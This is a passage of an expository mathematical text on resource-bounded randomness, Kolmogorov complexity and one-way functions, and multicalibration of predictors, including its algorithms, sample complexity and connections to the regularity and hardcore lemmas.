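- A sequence is *Schnorr random* if no computable martingale wins on it at a recognizable rate. This means that the capital must not exceed h(n) for infinitely many n, where h is any computable function that never decreases and grows without bound.

Every Martin-Löf random sequence is computably random, and every computably random sequence is Schnorr random, but neither converse holds. Computable randomness implies Church's condition because, as Schnorr proved, a computable gambler can win exponentially fast on any sequence that violates the law of large numbers. Schnorr randomness does not imply Church's condition, so changing the definition of a test can strengthen it in one respect and weaken it in another.

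### Gamblers with a time limit

Von Mises remarked that the fifth digits in a table of the logarithms of 1 to 10,000 look roughly like a collective. An algorithm can compute these digits, so they fail every definition above, but they may well pass quick tests. To describe such cases, we can restrict the class to martingales whose values a program can compute in t(n) steps from the n bits seen so far. In *Computability and Measure*, Terwijn (1998) calls a sequence *t(n)-random* if none of these martingales wins on it, and *p-random* if no polynomial-time martingale does.

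We can construct such a sequence by choosing its bits against all the gamblers at once. Suppose for now that we can compute the whole mixture M = m₁/2 + m₂/4 + m₃/8 + … at every step. The current value of M is the average of the two values it could take next, so at least one choice of the next bit does not increase M. If we always choose such a bit, M never exceeds its starting value, which is at most 1. The capital of gambler i therefore never exceeds 2^i, so no gambler wins.

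Two gamblers start with $1 each. The first sits out the first toss and afterwards bets half of his capital that the next bit repeats the last one. The second always bets half of her capital on a 1.

| Bit | First gambler's bet | Second gambler's bet | Bit chosen | m₁ | m₂ | m₁/2 + m₂/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 1 | 1 | 0.750 |
| 1 | none | 0.5 on 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.5 on 0 | 0.25 on 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.438 |
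| 3 | 0.25 on 1 | 0.375 on 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.219 |
| 4 | 0.125 on 0 | 0.1875 on 1 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.5625 | 0.203 |

The second gambler wins on bits 2 and 4, where letting her win costs less than letting the first gambler win. The four bits alternate, so a gambler who bets on alternation would have won on bits 2, 3 and 4, but no such gambler is on the list.

Two problems arise when the list contains every martingale with time bound t(n). First, we cannot add up infinitely many terms, so Terwijn lets gambler i join the sum at bit i with weight 4^−i. A gambler can at most double their money on each bit, so gambler i has at most 2^i by then and adds at most 2^−i to the mixture, which therefore never exceeds 2. Second, we cannot tell in general whether a program computes a martingale, so Terwijn lists all programs with the time bound and freezes a gambler's capital wherever the program's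 values violate the averaging condition.

### How much more time a winning test needs

With these repairs, computing the nth bit takes on the order of n⁴·t(n)·log t(n) steps. If the gamblers have n² steps, the construction needs about n⁶·log n. A gambler with enough time to run the construction can compute every bit in advance and bet everything each time, which turns $1 into more than $1 million after 20 bits. Gamblers with one time limit therefore cannot beat the prediction 1/2, while for gamblers with a polynomially larger limit it is wrong by the largest possible margin on every bit.

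The gap can be narrower than this construction suggests. Terwijn notes that for every c ≥ 1, there are sequences on which no martingale with time bound n^c wins but some martingale with time bound n^(c+1) does. Each additional power of n in the time bound therefore gives a strictly stronger notion of randomness.

Jack Lutz used time-bounded martingales to measure the size of complexity classes. A yes-or-no problem about bit strings becomes an infinite sequence if we list all strings in order of length and write down the answers. Strings of length ℓ are at positions around 2^ℓ, so time polynomial in the position is time 2^(cℓ) for some constant c. E is the class of problems solvable in time 2^(cℓ) for some constant c.

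E is countable, so it has probability zero under fair coin tosses, and so does every part of it. Ordinary probability therefore can't be used to distinguish small parts of E from large ones. *Resource-Bounded Measure* (Lutz, 2011) instead counts a part of E as negligible only if some polynomial-time martingale wins on every problem in it. This definition makes sense only if no such martingale wins on every problem in E, which Lutz proves by applying the method above to a single martingale, with an allowance for rounding errors. The proof constructs a problem by choosing, at every bit, the answer that leaves the gambler with less money. This problem is in E because each answer can be found in time polynomial in its position.

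No problem in E is p-random, since a polynomial-time gambler has enough time to compute the answers. The larger class E₂, with time limits such as 2^(ℓ²), does contain p-random problems. But for each fixed c, all but a negligible part of E is n^c-random. Wilber showed that E also contains problems that meet a weaker requirement. On these problems, all infinite sets decidable in polynomial time, used as guesses, agree with the right answer half the time in the limit. These guessers have time polynomial in ℓ, far less than the gamblers' 2^(cℓ).

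In *Resource Bounded Randomness and Weakly Complete Problems* (1994), Ambos-Spies, Terwijn and Zheng use these sequences to study which problems in E are hard. One problem *reduces* to another if a polynomial-time program translates each question of the first into a question of the second with the same answer. A problem in E is *complete* if everything in E reduces to it, and Lutz calls it *weakly complete* if the problems in E that reduce to it do not form a negligible part of E. Ambos-Spies and colleagues prove that all but a negligible part of E is weakly complete, and that some weakly complete problems are not complete, even if a reduction may use the answers to a fixed number of questions instead of one.

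The proof strengthens randomness by thinning out a sequence. It starts with an n²-random problem and keeps only the answers at positions of around N^(k+1), so that each becomes the answer at a position of around N in a new problem. A gambler on the old sequence has time measured by the old position, N^(k+1), so they can imitate any gambler on the new sequence who has only N^k steps. The new problem is therefore n^k-random, and it reduces to the old one because a program can easily work out which string to look up. Terwijn concludes that if a class such as NP contains an n²-random problem, it also contains a p-random one. It is unknown whether NP contains either, and a proof that it does would also prove that P ≠ NP.

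### Gamblers with a fixed memory

A much weaker gambler has only a fixed number of memory states, and the fraction of capital he bets depends only on his current state. A binary sequence is *normal* if, for every k, each block of k bits has limiting frequency 2^−k. Schnorr and H. Stimm showed in the early 1970s that a sequence is normal if and only if no finite-state gambler wins on it.

Normal sequences can be very easy to compute. Writing the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on one after another gives the sequence 11011100101…, which is normal, although a program can predict every bit by counting. The sequence also shows Ville's effect without any special construction. Every number begins with a 1, and the remaining bits balance out over all numbers of a given length, so the ones stay in the lead. After all numbers of up to 10 bits, ones make up 55.5% of the sequence's 9,217 bits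 and lead by 1,023. Their share falls towards 1/2 as the numbers get longer, but their lead keeps growing, so the gambler who stakes $1 on a 1 at every toss gets rich here too. A finite-state gambler cannot copy this strategy, because he can choose from only finitely many fractions of his capital to bet, and $1 becomes an ever smaller fraction as the capital grows.

### Short descriptions that are hard to find

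Another explanation for why 100 heads look suspicious is that a short program prints them. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. By this measure, a long string is random if no program much shorter than the string outputs it. Schnorr suggested in his book that a pseudorandom string might have a short program that takes unreasonably long to produce it. The output of a cryptographic generator has a short program that runs quickly but is hard to find.

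Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, prove that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is *mildly hard on average* to compute. Here K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t(n) steps, where n is the length of x and t is a polynomial with t(n) ≥ (1 + ε)n for some fixed ε > 0. Mildly hard on average means that there is a polynomial p such that no randomized polynomial-time algorithm computes K^t correctly on more than a fraction 1 − 1/p(n) of n-bit strings. By the results on one-way functions above, this hardness is also equivalent to the existence of pseudorandom generators.

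One direction is easy to see for an algorithm that never errs. Suppose a generator stretches 100 bits into 1,000. Every output has a short description, but fewer than one in a thousand random 1,000-bit strings has one shorter than 990 bits, because there are fewer than 2^990 such descriptions. An efficient algorithm for K^t would therefore distinguish the outputs from random strings. But the theorem concerns algorithms that may err on a small fraction of strings, and the outputs of an ordinary generator are so rare that the algorithm could be wrong on all of them. A full proof needs a generator whose outputs are much more common.

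The other direction uses a function that takes a number k and a program of k bits, runs the program for t(n) steps, and outputs k together with the result. Someone who could invert this function could find K^t(x) by asking for a 1-bit program that prints x, then a 2-bit program, and so on, until the inversion succeeds. Every n-bit string has a program slightly longer than n bits that prints it. On random inputs, the function therefore outputs x together with its shortest program length at most a factor of order n less often than coin tosses produce x. An inverter that rarely fails on the function's outputs must therefore succeed for most strings x. So if K^t is mildly hard, efficient inverters must fail noticeably often on this function, and a standard construction turns such a function into a fully one-way function.

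The theorem leaves open whether one-way functions exist, but it ties the question to a single natural problem. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) lists several later results that do the same. In one of them, Shuichi Hirahara showed that if NP is hard in the worst case, one-way functions exist exactly when approximating distributional Kolmogorov complexity is NP-hard under randomized reductions. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) distinguishes K^t, which concerns description length within a time limit, from certifying that a string is random when time is unlimited.

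The gap between two time limits also has practical uses. *A Complexity-Theoretic Approach to Proofs of Space* (2026) builds its constructions on a function f that can be computed in time T, although no short program can output f(x) within a much smaller time t, even when given x.

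## What does multicalibration require, and how is it achieved?

For a pseudorandom string or a random sequence, the prediction is 1/2 at every position. Lenders and hospitals need predictions that differ from case to case, and must learn them from recorded outcomes. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a lender whose data show that members of some community rarely repay loans. A learning algorithm may fit the other applicants more closely and give everyone in this community the same low probability of repayment. These predictions can be calibrated on the community as a whole, but they are much too low for the members who would repay.

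Multicalibration requires calibration on every group that a given class of simple computations can pick out, such as all combinations of four attributes or all small decision trees. The groups may overlap, and nobody has to know beforehand which ones matter. If a small decision tree can pick out the applicants who would repay, the predictions for those applicants have to be right on average.

The computation may use only the record, because an auditor who has seen the outcomes can always find a group that did better than predicted. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in city A and 20% in city B. It then rains on eight days in A and two in B. The mayor of A complains that sunny days in her city were given a higher chance of rain than sunny days in B. But nobody could have told A's sunny days from its rainy ones in advance,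 so her complaint doesn't show that the forecasts were faulty.

### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Let C be a class of groups, and let E_S stand for the average over the members of a group S. A predictor p is *multiaccurate* on C, with tolerance α, if for every S in C

| E_S[ p(x) − p\*(x) ] | ≤ α.

Multicalibration requires a predictor to be approximately calibrated within each group. For each group S in C, let the *cell* S_v be the members of S to whom the predictor gives probability v. The predictor is *multicalibrated* on C if, for every S in C and every v, the average of p\* over S_v is within α of v. Very small cells are exempt. Nobody observes p\*, but the share of 1s among the outcomes in a large cell is a good estimate of the average of p\* over that cell.

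Multiaccuracy and ordinary calibration each restrict the weight w in the formula for a test's advantage, E[w(x)·(y − p(x))]. In multiaccuracy, w may depend only on whether x belongs to S, and in ordinary calibration, only on the prediction p(x). In multicalibration, w may depend on both. Gopalan and Hu describe multicalibration as a form of indistinguishability in which the test may use only the case's group membership, prediction and outcome.

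Small cells are exempt because they can't be checked with data. If three people in a group get the prediction 0.4, the observed share of 1s will be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, none of which is good evidence about whether 0.4 was right. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore let the predictor fail on a fraction α of each group. Their algorithm rounds predictions into 1/λ bins and ignores any bin that holds less than a fraction αλ of the group. With α = λ = 0.1, there are ten bins and the algorithm ignores those with less than 1% of the group, so it ignores less than 10% of the group in total. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, instead exempt level sets that hold less than a fixed share of the whole population, and choose this share so small that the exempt cases hardly matter.

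In each cell that counts, the tolerance is relative to the cell's size. If it were relative to the whole population, a predictor could spread its predictions over thousands of slightly different values, making every cell too small for its error to exceed the tolerance.

### An example with four cells

Suppose a predictor assigns 0.3 to half the population and 0.7 to the other half, and a group S contains half of each level set. This makes four cells, each with a quarter of the population. Suppose also that everyone in a cell has the same true probability.

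| Cell | Prediction | True probability | Mean squared distance to p\* after correcting this cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.04 |
| In S | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Outside S | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| In S | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Outside S | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0 |

The predictor is calibrated, since the true probabilities average 0.3 where it predicts 0.3 and 0.7 where it predicts 0.7. It is also accurate on average in S, where both the predictions and the true probabilities average 0.5, and the same holds outside S. It therefore satisfies *calibrated multiaccuracy* (multiaccuracy plus ordinary calibration over the whole population), even though every prediction is off by 0.2.

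This is the XOR example again, since the predictions are too low exactly when the case is in S or the prediction is 0.7, but not both. To make money, a bettor needs to know both whether the case is in S and what the prediction is, and then gains 0.2 on every ticket. The predictor is miscalibrated within S, so multicalibration on S rules it out.

We can repair the predictor by going through the cells in the order of the table and setting each prediction to the true probability. Each correction removes an error of 0.2 from a quarter of the population, so the mean squared distance to p\* falls by 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01.

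After the first correction, the predictor fails tests that it passed before. The cases that still get 0.3 all have true probability 0.1, so the predictor is no longer calibrated over the whole population. The average prediction in S has risen to 0.6, so the predictor is no longer accurate on S either. The number of failed tests is therefore a poor measure of progress, and the distance to p\* works better because it falls at every step.

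### The audit-and-update algorithm

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues turn these repairs into an algorithm.

1. Start by predicting 1/2 for every case.
2. Look for a group in C and a bin of predictions whose common cell is large enough to count, and where the average outcome differs from the average prediction by more than α.
3. If there is such a cell, add the difference to every prediction in it, cut off any result below 0 or above 1, and return to step 2.
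4. If there is none, replace the predictions in each bin by their average and stop.

When the algorithm stops, the predictor is multicalibrated up to the rounding error λ. To show that it does stop, let β be the cell's share of the population, and let δ be the average of p\* − p over the cell. Adding δ to a prediction p reduces its squared distance to p\* by (p\* − p)² − (p\* − p − δ)² = 2δ(p\* − p) − δ². This reduction averages 2δ² − δ² = δ² over the cell, so the average squared distance over the whole population falls by βδ². The cut-off in step 3 can only bring p closer to p\*, because p\* always lies between 0 and 1.

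The mean squared distance starts at no more than 1/4 and cannot go below 0. If every group in C holds at least a share γ of the population, each corrected cell holds at least a share αλγ, so each update lowers the distance by more than α³λγ. The algorithm therefore makes at most 1/(4α³λγ) updates. When α, λ and γ are all 0.1, this bound is 25,000. In practice the algorithm has only estimates of the averages, but Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that the number of updates stays of the same order if the estimates are accurate to within α/4.

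Multiaccuracy takes fewer updates because the algorithm corrects whole groups at once. The same argument gives at most 1/(4α²γ) updates, or 250 with the same parameters. Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan had found this simpler procedure in 2009, when they proved a regularity lemma in complexity theory.

This argument assumes only that the values of p\* lie between 0 and 1. The bound is therefore the same even if the outcomes depend on the record through a computation too large for anyone to carry out, though the final predictor may then be far from p\*. In the original XOR example, with the groups "a = 1" and "b = 1", the algorithm makes no updates and stops at the constant prediction 1/2, with the distance still at 1/4.

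The predictor is also simple. Each update has the form "if x is in S and the current prediction is in this bin, add δ". If each group has a circuit of size s that decides membership, and λ = α, then chaining the updates gives a circuit of size on the order of s/(α⁴γ), not counting the arithmetic. This bound doesn't depend on the number of groups in C.

### Finding a violated group

The number of groups does matter for the running time, because step 2 has to search through them. With 1,000 yes-or-no attributes, fixing the values of four of them can define more than 600 billion groups. Checking them all after every update would take far too long, so it would help to have a search that uses how the groups are built.

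Learning theorists had studied this kind of search as *agnostic learning*, which doesn't assume that any function in the class explains the labels well. A *weak agnostic learner* receives cases with labels between −1 and 1. If some function in the class has correlation above ρ with the labels, the learner must return a function whose correlation with them is above τ, where τ may be much smaller than ρ. The returned function need not belong to the class.

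Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that such a learner can do this search. They label each case in a given bin of predictions with half its error, (p(x) − y)/2, and every other case with 0. If the predictor is badly miscalibrated on some group within the bin, membership in the group is correlated with these labels or with their negatives. The learner then returns a function h that is also correlated with them. This h may not describe any group in C, but subtracting a small multiple of h from the predictions in the bin, or adding it if the negatives were used, still brings them closer to p\*, by an amount of order τ². The bound on the number of updates therefore still holds, with different constants.

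Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that no method can avoid agnostic learning in general. Suppose some unknown group S in the class C is correlated with a set of labels. We can learn a predictor of the labels that is calibrated on the groups in C and on the whole population, and then guess the sign of each prediction. If S is tiny or the labels lean heavily to one side, a constant guess is good enough. Otherwise, the labels in S average noticeably more than 0, so calibration on S forces many of the predictions there to be noticeably different from 0. Calibration over the whole population means that wherever the prediction is v, the labels average about v. The guessed signs are therefore correlated with the labels, by at least ρ/4 − 4α.

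An efficient way to achieve multicalibration on a class would therefore be an efficient weak agnostic learner for that class, and researchers believe that no such learner exists for many classes. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues conclude that, under cryptographic assumptions, the time needed to achieve multicalibration must in general grow at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of groups. A small multicalibrated predictor always exists, and a modest number of updates is enough to reach it, but finding the next update can be infeasible.

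### How much data it takes

For multiaccuracy, the groups are known before anyone looks at the data, so a single sample can serve for all of them. Its size needs to grow only with log|C|/(α²γ), up to logarithmic factors. Multicalibration is harder because the cells depend on the current predictions, which the algorithm has already adjusted to the same sample. After many rounds, the algorithm may be correcting for chance patterns in the sample rather than real errors. Drawing a fresh sample for every update would avoid this but require far more data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead use differential privacy, a technique that adds noise so that no answer depends much on any one person's data. They prove that, because this limits how closely the corrections can follow the sample, on the order of log|C|/(α^(11/2)·γ^(3/2)) cases are enough.

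The best possible rate was unknown until 2026. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) measures the error on a group S by first taking, for each prediction v, the absolute value of the average of v − y on the cell S_v. It multiplies this value by the cell's share of the population and adds up the results over all v. The multicalibration error is the largest such sum over all groups. In the four-cell example, S has two cells, each with a quarter of the population and an error of 0.2, so the sum is 0.1. Small cells have little weight, so this measure needs no exemption for them.

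About ε^−3 cases are necessary and sufficient to bring this error down to ε, up to logarithmic factors. Ordinary calibration needs only about ε^−2, because one can estimate the overall average and predict it for everyone. The original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues needs about ε^−7, by the paper's conversion. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, multicalibration needs a million cases, ordinary calibration needs ten thousand, and the original algorithm needs 10¹⁴.

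The rate ε^−3 holds when the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks, but no faster than some power of 1/ε. With a fixed list of groups, ε^−2 is still enough. For example, ten groups divide the population into at most 1,024 pieces according to which groups each case belongs to, and one can estimate the average outcome in each piece.

The proof of the lower bound uses a line of roughly 1/ε points whose true probabilities rise in steps, with small differences in step height that the learner doesn't know. There are few groups, but combinations of them can approximate any division of the line into a left and a right part. A predictor that is multicalibrated on these groups must be close to the true probabilities on average, so the step heights can be estimated from its predictions. Detecting a difference of order ε at one point takes about 1/ε² outcomes, so about 1/ε points require about ε^−3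 outcomes in total.

The method that attains this rate produces a *randomized* predictor, which draws a new prediction each time it is used, so the same patient could get a different risk score on a second visit even if their record hasn't changed. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) estimates that an earlier deterministic method, which avoids this problem, needs about ε^−6 cases. According to Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, Georgy Noarov and Aaron Roth have since constructed a deterministic predictor that attains the best rate, using about ε^−3 + ε^−2·log|C| cases.

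These methods still go through the groups one by one. Okoroafor studies a learner that can only call a search procedure, which takes a list of weighted cases and returns the group with the largest weighted sum. His algorithm needs about d/ε³ cases, where d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of cases that its groups can divide in every possible way. Going through the groups, or through a finite list that approximates them, needs about ε^−3 + d/ε² cases. For ε = 0.01 and d = 10,000, the two approaches need about 10¹⁰ and 10⁸ cases, respectively. Okoroafor proves that when d is between about 1/ε and some power of 1/ε, no learner can avoid the extra factor of about 1/ε if it makes only polynomially many calls to such a procedure and knows nothing else about the class.

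He also finds that checking a finished predictor can be harder than learning one. The error on a group is the sum of the absolute errors on the predictor's m level sets, and we don't know in advance whether the predictor is too high or too low on each one. The direct method tries every combination, which takes 2^m calls to the search procedure. For some classes there is no efficient alternative, even for a rough estimate of the error, unless efficient randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP. These include classes where the search procedure is fast, so learning a multicalibrated predictor is feasible. A regulator who wants to know the multicalibration error of someone else's predictor may therefore face a harder computation than the people who trained it. A stricter measure, *swap multicalibration*, avoids this difficulty because it allows a different group for each level set,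 so one can check the level sets separately with 2m calls.

Calibrated multiaccuracy, the condition that the four-cell predictor satisfies, needs less data in general than full multicalibration. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026) prove this lower rate in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* and determine how much data is needed. For calibrated multiaccuracy, a randomized predictor does have an advantage over a deterministic one. Both differences vanish when the logarithm of the number of groups is about 1/ε, which for ε = 0.01 means about 10⁴³ groups.

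### Which quantities a predictor can calibrate

When outcomes are numbers rather than 0 or 1, such as days in hospital, we may want to predict their median or variance instead of their mean. For some of these quantities, a predictor that is correct on every input can still be miscalibrated. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for the variance with two equally common inputs. The outcome is always 1 at the first input and always 2 at the second, so the variance at each is 0, and the correct predictor predicts 0 for both. But calibration requires the prediction to match the variance of all the outcomes that received it, and the variance across both inputs is 1/4.

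No other predictor of the variance does better if the class contains the whole population and each input as its own group. Calibration on the two single-input groups requires predicting 0 at both inputs, but calibration on the whole population then requires predicting 1/4. The conflict disappears if the predictor outputs the mean together with the variance. It then outputs (1, 0) at one input and (2, 0) at the other, so the two inputs no longer share a level set.

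The variance cannot be multicalibrated because mixing two distributions with the same variance can produce a distribution with a different variance. Mixing two distributions with mean 5, however, always gives another with mean 5, and for continuous distributions the same is true of the median and other quantiles. *The Statistical Scope of Multicalibration* (Noarov and Roth, 2023) proves that, under mild technical conditions, a continuous quantity can be multicalibrated if and only if mixing preserves it in this way. This is equivalent to the quantity being *elicitable*, meaning that for some loss function it is always the prediction with the smallest average loss. Squared error works for the mean, and absolute error for the median.

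Their theorem excludes several quantities that banks use to measure risk, including expected shortfall, the average loss in, say, the worst 5% of cases. Like the variance, expected shortfall can be calibrated if the predictor also announces the quantity it depends on, here the quantile where the worst 5% begin. Each added quantity requires more data. For k quantities, each defined relative to the ones before it, Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues establish a rate of about ε^−(k+2) under their regularity conditions. At ε = 0.01, this means around 10⁸ cases for a quantile with its expected shortfall, and 10¹⁰ for mean, variance and skewness together.

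### Whether ordinary training is enough

Most predictors come from training a model to make a loss such as the squared error small, without any search for violated groups. There is an argument that this should often give multicalibration anyway, and it uses the same bookkeeping as the audit-and-update algorithm. Suppose that p has the smallest average squared error of all neural networks of size n. Suppose also that some small network c, which reads the case and the prediction and has outputs between −1 and 1, finds a pattern in the errors, so that E[c·(y − p)] ≥ ε. Then the combined predictor p + εc has a smaller error:

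E[(y − p)²] − E[(y − p − εc)²] = 2ε·E[c·(y − p)] − ε²·E[c²] ≥ 2ε² − ε² = ε².

If c has size k, the combination is a network of size n + k′, where k′ is k plus the small amount that combining the networks adds. A violation at size n therefore means that the smallest possible error drops by at least ε² when the size increases to n + k′. The error is at most 1/4 to begin with, since a network can always output 1/2, so it can drop by ε² at most 1/(4ε²) times. For ε = 0.1, this means that at most 25 of the sizes n, n + k′, n + 2k′ and so on can have a violation.

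Jarosław Błasiok and colleagues, who proved a theorem of this kind, call the exceptional sizes "unlucky". At such a size, a slightly larger network could learn a pattern that the best network of that size misses. The theorem doesn't identify the unlucky sizes. It also assumes that training finds a network whose error on the whole population is close to the smallest possible, which is usually impossible to verify for a large network trained on a finite sample. The argument makes it plausible that large, well-trained networks are multicalibrated with respect to much smaller ones, but doesn't show this for any particular network.

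Good overall accuracy is not enough for multicalibration. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, simulated data in which the outcome depends on five continuous features and two yes-or-no features that define groups. They compared a random forest, which averages many decision trees, with a simple linear model. The forest often had the smaller squared error overall but could still have larger average errors within groups. The linear model's advantage within groups has little to do with accuracy. When a linear regression includes an indicator for a group, its errors on the training data average exactly zero in that group. When Ye and Li withheld the group features, the linear model's errors within groups grew.

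The audit-and-update algorithm can start from a trained model that fails the audit instead of from the constant 1/2. With exact averages, every update brings the predictions closer to p\*, so the repair shouldn't reduce accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that if the multicalibrated predictor is also calibrated on the level sets of the original model, its mean squared distance to p\* is smaller than the original's by at least the mean squared change in the predictions minus (4α + λ). The repair therefore improves accuracy whenever the mean squared change exceeds 4α + λ.

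Ye and Li find that, on a finite sample, continued updates lower the calibration error but raise the prediction error, because the later corrections increasingly fit noise. Their version of the algorithm uses one part of the data to propose corrections and a separate part to measure how large the violations are. It stops when the largest violation on the second part falls below the tolerance, and they prove that the predictor is then multicalibrated, given enough data. If the tolerance is too strict for the amount of data, the algorithm keeps running until it fits noise.

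## Why are regularity and hardcore lemmas the mathematics of multicalibration?

The audit-and-update algorithm stops after a bounded number of updates, however complicated the true probabilities are. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan had already proved a theorem of this kind in 2009, in order to replace complicated functions with simple ones in proofs about computation. Their theorem implies several older results in complexity theory, and multicalibration gives stronger versions of those results.

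### A simple stand-in for any function

Let g be any function that assigns each case x a number between 0 and 1, and let F be a class of tests f whose values also lie between 0 and 1. By the *regularity lemma* of Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, for every ε > 0 there is a *simulator* h, built from on the order of 1/ε² tests in F, such that for every f in F

| E[ f(x)·(g(x) − h(x)) ] | ≤ ε.

Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan point out that this condition is exactly multiaccuracy, with p\* in place of g and membership in a group as the test. The tolerance ε applies to the error averaged over the whole population, so in a group that makes up 10% of the population, the average error can be as large as 10ε.

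The proof uses the same kind of updates as the algorithm for multiaccuracy. It starts with h = 1/2 everywhere. Whenever some test f has E[f·(g − h)] above ε, it adds εf to h, and whenever this correlation is below −ε, it subtracts εf. Each step lowers the mean squared distance between g and h by more than ε², so there are at most 1/(4ε²) steps. With ε = 0.01, the simulator combines at most 2,500 tests.

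Relative to a bounded class of tests, any true function g therefore splits into a simple part h and a remainder g − h that looks like noise. The split is not unique, since h = g also passes every test and leaves no remainder, but g may be far too complicated to compute.

As with multicalibration, finding the small circuit for h can be infeasible, and Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan note that this may be true even if g belongs to F. Dwork, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back*, also prove that no general method can give multiaccurate predictors that are more efficient than the functions they are tested against, although cryptographic generators might suggest otherwise. Dwork and Tankala's supersimulators avoid this barrier by changing the order of quantifiers.

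### Where a hard function is hard

Suppose that every simple function gets a yes-or-no question g wrong on at least a fraction δ of inputs. Different functions might fail on different inputs, but Russell Impagliazzo proved in 1995 that there is a single set, called a *hardcore set*, on which all of them do hardly better than a coin toss. His proof gave a set containing a fraction δ of all inputs, and Thomas Holenstein improved this to 2δ in 2005. No larger fraction is possible in general, because a function that errs half the time on a fraction 2δ of inputs and never elsewhere has an overall error of δ.

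Parity, which is 1 if a string has an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise, gives an example. Consider circuits with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many gates, where each gate may read any number of wires. Johan Håstad showed in the 1980s that such circuits cannot guess the parity of a long random string noticeably better than a coin toss. Let g be the parity of the remaining bits if a string begins with 11, and 0 otherwise. Always answering 0 is wrong on 1/8 of inputs, and no circuit of this kind does noticeably better. So δ is about 1/8, and the strings that begin with 11 form a hardcore set containing 1/4 of all inputs.

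*Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (Gopalan, Prabhakaran and Tankala, 2026) states the hardcore lemma as saying that one of two cases holds. In the easy case, averaging on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² functions from the class and comparing the result with a threshold gives the right answer on at least a fraction 1 − δ of inputs. In the hard case, there is a hardcore *measure*, which gives every input a weight between 0 and 1. The weights average at least 2δ, and no function in the class is right on more than a fraction 1/2 + ε of the total weight. If the class is not too large compared with the number of inputs, including each input with probability equal to its weight turns the measure into a hardcore set.

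The same paper reinterprets these weights as noise. If we replace every answer outside the hardcore set with a coin toss, all the answers look random to the class. A function is harder if it takes less noise to make its answers look random. In the parity example, the coin tosses change half of the answers on 3/4 of the inputs, or 3/8 of all answers. Any circuit in the class is wrong on about half of the noisy answers, and the noise can account for at most 3/8 of all answers, so the circuit must be wrong on at least about 1/2 − 3/8 = 1/8 of the original answers.

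This view also explains the factor of 2 that took ten years to find. If the correct answer y is either 1 or −1, the *hinge loss* of a score a is 1 − a·y, or 0 if that is negative. Gopalan and colleagues show that the largest density of a hardcore measure equals the smallest average hinge loss of any weighted sum of functions in the class, with a small penalty for large weights. Comparing a score between −1 and 1 with a random threshold in that range gives a yes-or-no answer. This answer is wrong with probability (1 − a·y)/2, which is half the hinge loss. If all such answers are wrong on at least a fraction δ of inputs, the average hinge loss is always at least 2δ, and so is the largest density.

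### From a simulator to a hardcore set

Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan derived Impagliazzo's version of the lemma from a simulator h. They give each input the weight |g(x) − h(x)|, so inputs count more if the simulator is further from the right answer. Take any test f that answers 0 or 1. Under these weights, the amount by which its right answers outweigh its wrong ones is

E[ |g − h|·(2f − 1)(2g − 1) ] = E[ (2f − 1)·(g − h) ],

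because g is always 0 or 1. The right-hand side is small by the regularity lemma, provided that the class contains the constant test 1. So f does hardly better than a coin toss on the weighted inputs.

The average weight, E|g − h|, is the error rate of answering 1 with probability h(x). This rule is simple, so by assumption its error rate is at least δ. Measuring the advantage relative to the weighted inputs requires dividing by this average, so the simulator needs a tolerance of order εδ and uses on the order of 1/(ε²δ²) tests.

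To reach density 2δ, we must increase the weights without letting any exceed 1. Suppose that g is 1 on a fraction v of the level set where h = v. The weights there are 1 − v where g is 1 and v where g is 0, so they average 2v(1 − v). Dividing them by the larger of v and 1 − v makes the largest weight 1 and raises the average to 2·min(v, 1 − v). These averages require h to be calibrated, since the fraction of ones must be v. The divisor also varies between level sets, so a test's errors on different level sets may no longer cancel. Multicalibration solves both problems because it controls the errors on each level set separately.

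### A hardcore set in every piece

Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan use this to prove a stronger lemma that doesn't assume that g is hard. They divide the inputs into pieces, which are the level sets of a multicalibrated predictor and number on the order of 1/ε. Within each piece that is not too small, no test can tell g from tosses of a single coin that lands 1 with probability v. The *balance* of the piece, b, is the smaller of v and 1 − v. The piece has a hardcore set (more exactly, a hardcore measure) containing a fraction 2b of its inputs.

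Suppose 1,000 inputs are split into two pieces. The answer is 1 for 10% of the inputs in piece A and 70% of those in piece B.

| | Piece A | Piece B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Inputs with answer 1 | 60 | 280 | 340 |
| More common answer | 0 | 1 | |
| Errors if one always gives it | 60 | 120 | 180 |
| Size of the hardcore set | 120 | 240 | 360 |

The hardcore set in piece A consists of all 60 inputs with answer 1 and 60 random inputs with answer 0. In piece B, it consists of all 120 inputs with answer 0 and 120 random inputs with answer 1. A test can do noticeably better than a coin toss on such a set only if its values tend to differ between the ones and the zeros. Within a piece,

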